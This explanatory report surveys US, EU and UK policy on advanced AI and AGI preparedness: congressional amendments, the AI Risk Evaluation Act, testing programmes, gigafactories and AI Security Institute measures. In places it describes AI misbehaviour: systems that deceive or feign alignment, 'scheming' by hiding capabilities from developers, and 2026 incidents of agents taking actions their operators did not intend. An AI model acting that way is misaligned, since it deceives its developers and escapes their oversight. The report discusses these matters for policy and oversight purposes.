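Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a much more demanding programme in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have made an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" a permanent duty of the Pentagon's AI office, whereas the steering committee had an end date.

Harrigan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". They include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion, research, self-improvement and autonomous action. Harrigan's definition sets a higher standard than Rounds's, which compared AI with human intelligence in general, and naming the domains makes the definition easier to test. Harrigan did not say how many domains a system would have to master. The Pentagon would also have defined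 several tiers of AGI itself, based on the capabilities that matter most for national security, such as strategic deception and the ability to build more powerful AI. Officials could then have tied purchases or intelligence collection to a particular tier, instead of arguing about whether AGI had arrived.

The work would have gone roughly in this order:

1. Officials would run wargames and other exercises to find out how advanced AI could cause a crisis, upset existing war plans or create an opportunity for the United States.
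2. They would write a response plan for each scenario, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and data centre operators in an emergency.
3. They would identify the legal powers, staff and relationships that the Pentagon lacks for carrying out those plans.

Section 1535 requires none of these steps. They are useful because an exercise can expose problems that a strategy paper would miss. For example, planners might assume that the Pentagon can get a company to shut down a data centre at night. An exercise would show whether anyone knows whom to call or has the authority to insist.

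Harrigan also wanted strategies to protect model weights, and the key technical insights behind them, from foreign states. The AI office would decide which systems would be gravely dangerous in an adversary's hands and consider using the Energy Department's methods for protecting nuclear weapons information. But the government controls most nuclear weapons work, while private companies create model weights and copy them to many machines to serve customers. Applying the same secrecy to AI would require much more government control of those companies than any measure in the AI Action Plan would.

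The amendment addressed the AI office's lack of staff. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would have needed a graduate education in AI or a related subject, or equivalent experience. They would have spent periods of at least 90 days at leading AI companies to keep their knowledge up to date. The office would have set measurable targets and explained any failures to Congress every year. But Harrigan included no money for this, and the office had struggled to fill 10 posts.

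Much of Harrigan's amendment resembles one that Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan had offered to the previous year's defence bill. Moolenaar's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), focused more on loss of control. He wanted the Pentagon to study AI systems that deceive people or only pretend to share their developers' aims, to check whether the government could detect early warning signs, and to plan for a crisis caused by an uncontrolled system. Harrigan kept the exercises and listed deception and autonomy among the capabilities to track, but left out the separate study of uncontrolled AI.

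Harrigan's initiative appears to have failed. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Harrigan had placed the initiative in the research title, but that title has no section on AGI in the later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

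### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Both Harrigan and Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to study a single, highly secure project in which the government would develop AGI or other very advanced AI itself. Harrigan's version covered the chain of command, location, staff, defences against spies and plans for emergencies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had gone further in November 2024, advising Congress to create and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project top priority for supplies.

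One argument for such a project depends on how much it matters to be first. If AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead might grow quickly, and the country behind might never catch up. A national project could also get electricity and chips faster than companies competing for both. The security argument doesn't depend on a race. Several companies now hold model weights that foreign spies would like to steal, and one guarded site with vetted staff would be easier to defend. Moolenaar treated the project mainly as a security measure, one possible way to keep dangerous systems from adversaries.

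A project on this scale would be hard to hide, and it could provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expected great powers to threaten. American legislators have given this view some support. In his amendment, Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to identify the best ways to disrupt Chinese AI projects, and Banks wanted to know how China might sabotage American ones. If Washington would consider attacking a Chinese Manhattan Project, it should expect Beijing to consider attacking an American one. A central site would offer better protection against theft, but it would also give an attacker a single target.

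The historical comparison is weak in other ways. No private company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, but today's companies already employ many of the best AI researchers and own much of the computing power. A government project would have to take these over, pay the companies for work they are already doing, or compete with them. The physicists also knew what they were trying to build, whereas the commission defines AGI as a system better than the best human minds at every task, which leaves it unclear when the programme would be finished.

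Any lead might also be brief, because if costs keep falling as fast as Ball estimated, rivals could soon reproduce much of what the project achieved. Supporters would answer that the leader will have moved further ahead by then, with AI doing the research. This factual disagreement is close to Banks's question to the steering committee about whether self-improving AI could give one country a lasting advantage. Section 1535 doesn't mention a central project, but the committee must estimate the infrastructure and resources advanced AI will require, so it could consider one in its January report.

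## The Senate bill to test advanced AI before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would give the Department of Energy some authority over AI companies, which the Pentagon's steering committee lacks. Developers of the largest models would have to let the government test their models, and a developer that refused could not release its model. Congress has not passed the bill.

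### Which developers the bill covers

The Senate bill applies to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that downloaded an open-weight model above that threshold and heavily retrained it for its own product would have the same duties as the company that originally trained it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves unclear how to count some of the computing used to train a model. Developers train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good answers. The bill doesn't specify whether to add the stages together, or whether to include failed runs and the computing used to generate training data. A developer near the threshold could get a total above or below it, depending on what is counted.

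It would also be hard to catch a developer that miscounted the operations used to train its model. Only developers above the threshold have to give the department information, so if a company reported 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, the Energy Secretary could not use the bill to demand its records. The Secretary may propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is about as difficult as passing a new law.

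### What the department would receive and test

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over:

- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the interface or other software through which it runs
- detailed information about its training and design.

Testers would estimate how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this to include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", such as hiding capabilities from the developer. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Testers would try to get round the system's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those they expect real attackers to use.

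Parts of this definition would be difficult to test. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asks for 200. Almost any model would have an incident by that standard. Damage to labour markets depends on how employers use a model, which a laboratory test cannot measure. The department would have to interpret both terms much more narrowly than Hawley and Blumenthal wrote them.

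A bad test result would not stop a release. The bill bars deployment only if a developer fails to take part or to supply what the Secretary asks for. It has no approval step or pass mark, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the programme as "pre-market approvals". The bill also does not state that the department must finish testing before the developer releases the model.

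### One developer's path through the programme

Suppose the bill had become law on 1 January 2026, and an imaginary company, Calder AI, had started training a model that April on 50,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

1. The run passes 10^26 operations on day 59 and ends on day 90 at about 1.5 × 10^26. The department could try to ask for information at the start, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Calder's lawyers might reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" above the threshold, and that theirs has not reached it yet.
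2. In July the Secretary requests the weights, code and training data. The bill sets no deadline for delivery and no rules on how the department must store them.
3. Calder's staff begin using the model to write software and run experiments. The bill allows this, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.
4. The department's testers get round the safeguards and find that the model can help plan an attack on a power grid. They send Calder a formal report on the risks.
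5. Calder releases the model the next day without fixing the problem. It has taken part and supplied everything the Secretary requested, so it may sell access or publish the weights.

If Calder had refused to hand over the weights, it would have owed at least $1 million a day, even if it never released the model. The bill sets no maximum, and a 60-day dispute would have cost at least $60 million. Biometric Update described the fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. But for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than 4 per cent of daily revenue.

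The bill has no transition period, so its ban on deployment would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before developers had a programme to join. Calder also avoided this problem by starting in April.

### Superintelligence and the options for Congress

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

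- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control, with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill's definition requires about the same level of ability as Senator Rounds's definition of AGI, but it is narrower because it also requires autonomy and the potential for self-modification. A system far more intelligent than any person would not qualify if it had no prospect of altering itself. However, a developer could not avoid meeting the definition just by switching off a dangerous feature, since the feature would be easy to switch back on.

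The definition affects only the department's research, which would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalisation would be a more forceful way to create the kind of central government project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended.

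Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing, and propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also suggest how to keep the rules effective as algorithms improve, and whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

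If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the department would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review* that it would also have to do this without new funding.

### Arguments for and against the bill

Hawley said the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that national security, civil liberties and labour protections should not "take a back seat to AI", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Blumenthal accused companies of rushing unsafe products to market without basic testing. The senators presented the bill as a way to gather evidence before Congress decides how to regulate. CAISI's voluntary testing can supply some of that evidence, but a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

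In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, called the bill "a great first step" but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. MIRI also wanted the plan for permanent oversight to cover superintelligence projects abroad, probably through international agreements that let governments verify compliance.

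Concern about internal use has grown much stronger since MIRI raised it. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked that models be independently examined before both internal and external deployment. Under S. 2938, a developer could run an unreleased model on its own computers for months while the department was still waiting to test it.

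Testing before release also misses problems that appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has urged lawmakers to combine testing with a system for reporting harmful events, according to Biometric Update. The bill doesn't include one. Its annual reports to Congress would draw on the department's tests, so they might never mention a failure at a customer's site.

Coyle objected to the bill for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that a duty to hand over information, backed by penalties, is "a de facto regulatory scheme" even though the department would have no formal power to regulate AI. He expected it to grow into active regulation, since the bill doesn't forbid that. He also warned that the bill wouldn't stop the department from sharing what it received, including in response to freedom of information requests.

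Coyle is right that the programme would be compulsory and that this is a form of regulation. But a US agency needs authority from Congress to set binding standards, and it doesn't gain that authority just because a law doesn't forbid it. Theft is a more serious danger than disclosure under freedom of information law, which already exempts trade secrets and classified material. The department could hold the weights of several companies' best models, and the bill sets no security requirements for storing them, though the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

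### Frontier models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company's models have improved. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. S. 2938 would therefore miss most of that year's Claude models, whichever training stages the department decided to count.

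The bill would still cover at least one frontier model. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement does not rule out its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI published by Our World in Data. The bill would cover GPT-6 Astra but exempt some competing models because their developer trained them more efficiently.

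Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that better algorithms produced much of the recent improvement, and that AI could speed this up as it does more algorithmic research. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed the California law SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

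Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates AI. In October it was circulating a draft federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than a rival House proposal. But a lower compute threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than its competitors. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, so more of its models are trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

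If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in roughly a year, as Ball estimated, a threshold of 10^25 training operations would make up for only about one year of progress. It would also cover more models with modest abilities from less efficient developers. Setting the threshold by capability would avoid both problems, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows what it can do, whereas a developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance. A sensible rule might therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and base any further duties on the results.

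backslashN thought the figures were also a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. A cluster of 2,500 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 117 days under the assumptions used for Calder. But developers need chips for more than the final training run. They also need them for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and McCandlish stressed that compute remains important to AI research. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run.

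### The bill's fate

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill appears to have gone no further. By mid-September 2026 it had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators from both parties expected no AI legislation to move, even though the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

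### Three proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Unlike S. 2938, each would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department instead of the Energy Department.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
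|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | No licence | Licence needed | No licence, but models must meet government safety standards |
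| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers almost immediately |
| Limits on the pace of capability growth | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |

The MONITOR Act has the strictest rule on release because developers would have to wait for permission. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to find a reason to stop a model, but its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. This would close the gap that let Calder's staff use an untested model. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a financial reason to prevent incidents the evaluators had not foreseen.

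Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, which the groups that wrote to the Senate in September considered a minimum requirement.

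Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of progress. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models, such as computing power. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would address the possibility that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them.

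Limiting capability growth requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a company could keep loss constant and still produce a much more capable model. CAISI would need to combine pretraining loss with tests of finished models.

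Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, emphasised clear rules for companies and an outside check on their work. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, and models change a great deal in 18 months.

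S. 2938 will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce their proposals. Democrats will control the new Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

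## The European Union's and the United Kingdom's plans

The European Commission and the British government both mention AGI in official policy. The Commission cites it as a reason to build very large data centres, while British ministers have mostly described it as a danger that the state must be able to recognise and handle. By December 2026 the EU had binding rules for developers of powerful models, whereas Britain had a strong testing team but no law giving the team access to the models.

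### AI factories

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission expects the next generation of models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". It argues that Europe's existing supercomputers are too small to train such models. It mentions AGI again in a passage on investment, arguing that companies working at the frontier need help to raise much more capital. Neither passage discusses what Europe should do if someone else builds AGI first, or if a system escapes its developer's control.

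The plan supports two types of facility. An AI factory combines a public supercomputer suited to AI with data, training courses and staff who help companies use it. A gigafactory is a much larger data centre that private companies would run and governments would buy computing time from.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, had chosen 13 AI factories by March 2025. The Commission expected them all to be fully operational by the end of that year. They were part of €10 billion of investment between 2021 and 2027. There were 19 by July 2026, plus 13 "antennas" that give companies elsewhere remote access to a factory's computer, according to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

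Some of the new machines are well behind schedule. EuroHPC didn't invite bids to build MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg and AI:AT in Austria, which belong to two of the original 13 factories, until February 2026. It invited bids for NLAIF in the Netherlands, a later addition, in March. A factory can offer advice or time on an older computer until its new machine is ready.

### Gigafactories

In April 2025 the Commission wanted up to five gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them. It planned to publish the official call for bids by the end of the year. But EuroHPC first needed a wider legal mandate, which Regulation 2026/150 gave it in January 2026. It opened the call on 30 July.

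The call is for seven gigafactories in two sizes. The table, based on EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), gives the minimum requirements and the EU's contribution to each site. EuroHPC measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same performance.

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
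| Capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money already committed | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money from the next budget | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The arrangement works as follows:

1. A group of companies and public bodies finances and builds the site, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4–5 billion.
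2. The group has up to 18 months from signing the contract to open the site with its initial chips.
3. For the next five years the EU and national governments pay for a guaranteed share of the computing time. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match them.
4. If the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, includes the money, the group has up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

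This protects taxpayers if a project fails, since they pay nothing until the computers work, but it also means that most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) contrasts the headline figure of €30 billion with the roughly €1 billion the EU has firmly committed. A further €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have yet to agree. National governments would match both sums, and private investors would supply more than €20 billion.

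The committed money pays for much smaller facilities than the Commission first described. If all seven sites open at the minimum size, they will have a total of 220,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 600,000 after expansion. A medium site would open with about as much computing power as the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which EuroHPC estimates at 24,000 H100 equivalents. The target is also easier to meet than it sounds because it is measured in H100 equivalents, whereas the 2025 plan counted processors. A full-size large gigafactory needs 100,000 H100 equivalents, which 40,000 chips 2.5 times as fast as the H100 would provide.

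Such a site could still train a frontier model. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 275 days to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-6 Astra. A large site's opening phase, with 40,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that.

Getting the whole site for that long would be harder. The operator has to sell most of the capacity to paying customers and only has to make its best efforts to provide a single large block for public projects such as training a foundation model. Governments would also take 40 to 50 per cent of their initial computing time as ready-made AI services, which EuroHPC considers most useful to public administrations and small businesses. Offering these services is a sensible way to spread the use of AI, but it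 has little to do with the Commission's argument about AGI.

### Missing bids and American customers

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October, having received none, it moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline was weak evidence of low interest, but EuroHPC then granted two more extensions. On 5 November it gave medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Later that month it gave bidders for large sites until 30 December to prepare their proposals, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las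 gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. It had aimed to have the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A group that signs a contract in April 2027 and takes the full 18 months allowed would open its gigafactory in October 2028.

The Commission also wants the gigafactories to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The company or public body that leads each project must be under European control, core data must stay in the EU, and operators must have a European software system running within four years of opening. The rules encourage but do not require European chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware, which fits its promise to buy American chips.

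The gigafactories' customers may also be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that large cloud companies can be "anchor customers", which sign up early for a large share of the capacity. The services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen the end users. The companies most able to make a gigafactory profitable therefore probably include those whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. EuroHPC asks bidders for a timetable for adding more European customers. Meeting it depends on European demand growing as planned, and Open Future doubts that Europe's AI companies and researchers will necessarily need computing on this scale.

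### Frontier AI in the Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) mainly aims to increase the use of existing AI. Only 13.5 per cent of EU businesses were using AI. The Commission set aside about €1 billion from existing programmes for AI in healthcare, robotics, transport and other fields.

The strategy also has some measures for frontier AI:

- **Manufacturing:** the Commission will support frontier models and AI agents for industry. Companies would pool their data through trusted third parties, so that developers have enough to train on without the companies exposing trade secrets to one another.
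- **Space:** it will support "sovereign frontier models" and agents with safety built into their design.
- **Defence:** it will provide highly secure computing, possibly in an AI factory or gigafactory, to train models for defence and space.

The strategy notes an expectation that frontier models could bring "strategic and military superiority", similar to the reasoning behind the American plans. But the €1 billion is spread over many industries and is less than a quarter of the estimated cost of one gigafactory. The specialised models could help a car factory or a satellite operator without bringing Europe closer to AGI.

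### The case for an AGI Preparedness Report

Researchers at RAND Europe, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities make the most detailed argument that these plans fall short. Their report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They base this on recent annual growth of about fivefold in training compute, 3.6-fold in training data and threefold in the efficiency of algorithms. They found no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030, though they stress that the dates are very uncertain.

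If AGI does arrive, they expect the countries that use it well to gain large economic and military advantages. Europe would start from a weak position:

- It has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75 per cent in the United States.
- Its best models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones.
- EU start-ups attract 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI.
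- Electricity costs more than in the United States, and many of the best researchers leave for richer American companies.

The computing figure may even overstate Europe's position, because it counts machines by location. Open Future notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new data centre capacity in Europe.

Europe has some bargaining power through its large market and ASML's monopoly on advanced lithography machines. In theory, it could trade access to its market and these machines for access to foreign models. Negele and colleagues doubt this would work well in practice, because using ASML as a threat could provoke a larger dispute, and countries with very powerful AI might not want to share it on any terms.

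They also criticise how the EU makes policy. Several Commission departments and 27 governments share responsibility for AI with little coordination, and the need for consensus slows decisions in a crisis. Many of the powers that would matter most, including defence and intelligence, belong to national governments. Because Europe has few leading AI companies, its officials often depend on outsiders to tell them what the technology can do.

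Negele and colleagues therefore want the Commission President to order an AGI Preparedness Report. Their model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Someone with similar authority and technical credibility would lead a small expert team, finish within months and present the results to national leaders at a special meeting. The report would set out which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself, how to prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and what kind of international agreement on AGI Europe should seek.

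A report may be a reasonable first response, because Europe has not yet worked out whether it is more likely to invest too early or fail to secure access. The researchers argue that it could lose a lot either way. For example, the Commission has chosen the size of its gigafactories before deciding whether Europe needs to train its own frontier models or mainly run other people's models securely. Training would probably require guaranteeing researchers the use of an entire site for months, while Europe could run other people's models at smaller sites and spend more on protecting them.

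The report's main weakness would be political, because governments could agree with all of it and still refuse to share intelligence or pay for a common project. Draghi's name drew attention to Europe's economic problems, but national leaders still had to act on the advice.

### Did the Commission believe the hype?

Other critics say the Commission takes claims about AGI too seriously. At a budget conference in 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. Negele and colleagues quote her as adding, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In an open letter that November, a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. They argued that it had no scientific basis and repeated marketing by AI company executives, who profit when governments believe that AGI is near.

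The criticism of the Commission's sources is fair. A government that plans to spend billions on AI infrastructure shouldn't take its forecast from the people who will sell it the chips or the models. This is also a good argument for a preparedness report based on an independent review of the evidence.

But the critics' case was weaker if they meant that rapid progress was unlikely. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably finish. That length had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and recent models were well ahead of the trend. These results suggest that planning for much more capable systems is reasonable, even if some of the people who first recommended it had an interest in doing so. They don't confirm von der Leyen's date, since "human reasoning" is too vague to test.

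### Britain's computing targets

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, also recommended much more public computing power. It proposed expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. The government accepted this and agreed to create AI Growth Zones, where private data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections faster.

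The main machine in the AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. Twenty times that number would be about 109,000 chips, slightly more than the minimum for one full-size gigafactory. In its Compute Roadmap, published the same month, the government committed up to £2 billion to public computing, including a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

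Britain's target is much smaller than the EU's plan for seven gigafactories, but it depends less on finding private investors. Researchers apply for time on a public machine, so an official could reserve a large part of it for safety research without negotiating with commercial customers. The government relies on companies, including the American firms that promised investment alongside the US-UK technology deal, for larger private data centres.

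### From AI safety to AI security

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also warned that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, would be catastrophic, and this risk remained part of the institute's work. The government said in an official answer in January 2026 that AGI must be taken seriously.

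The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who test models and develop ways to reduce their risks. It has also compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing a closed model before its release therefore gives the government only a short warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. The result covers only cyber tasks, but early warning is particularly useful there because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses.

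The institute depends on developers' cooperation. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that British officials had spent weeks working with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, which suggests that this access was not guaranteed. The officials succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

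Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as demands for regulation grew. A developer that dislikes the institute's findings could decline to share its next model. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, Narayan was still promising to legislate "wherever necessary".

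### The British measures of October 2026

Ministers became more concerned about loss of control after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, working for hours or days with little supervision, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of the cases and that the AI Security Institute had reported at least one of its own. The institute's experience shows that testing powerful agents also carries risks.

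On 12 October Narayan announced several measures:

1. **Cyber defence.** Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to search government software for security flaws. They found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government is extending the programme, starting with the systems most at risk.
2. **Incident response.** The government will create a specialist capability for major incidents with AI agents. It would find out what had gone wrong, contain the danger and help those affected.
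3. **Reporting.** Ministers are considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is in the House of Lords, to cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses.
4. **Verification.** The government will explore whether Britain's hardware industry can help outsiders check developers' claims about how they built or run a system.

The cyber defence programme is the only one of these with results so far. It also helps against human hackers, so it will be worth having even if AI agents cause no major incident.

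Incident response is the most unusual idea. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that an incident with AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. An agent can copy a successful attack to thousands of computers before officials can meet. A response team would need contacts at every major developer and cloud company, experts who can read an agent's logs, and someone with the authority to order a shutdown.

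Outsiders cannot yet assess any of this. Narayan announced that the government will "establish" a specialist capability, but in the detailed passage of his statement he said only that officials are "developing our plans". He gave no budget, staff numbers or opening date. He also did not explain who could order a company to stop an agent, which would be especially difficult if the agent were running on servers in the United States. An exercise like the ones Representative Harrigan proposed for the Pentagon would quickly expose these gaps.

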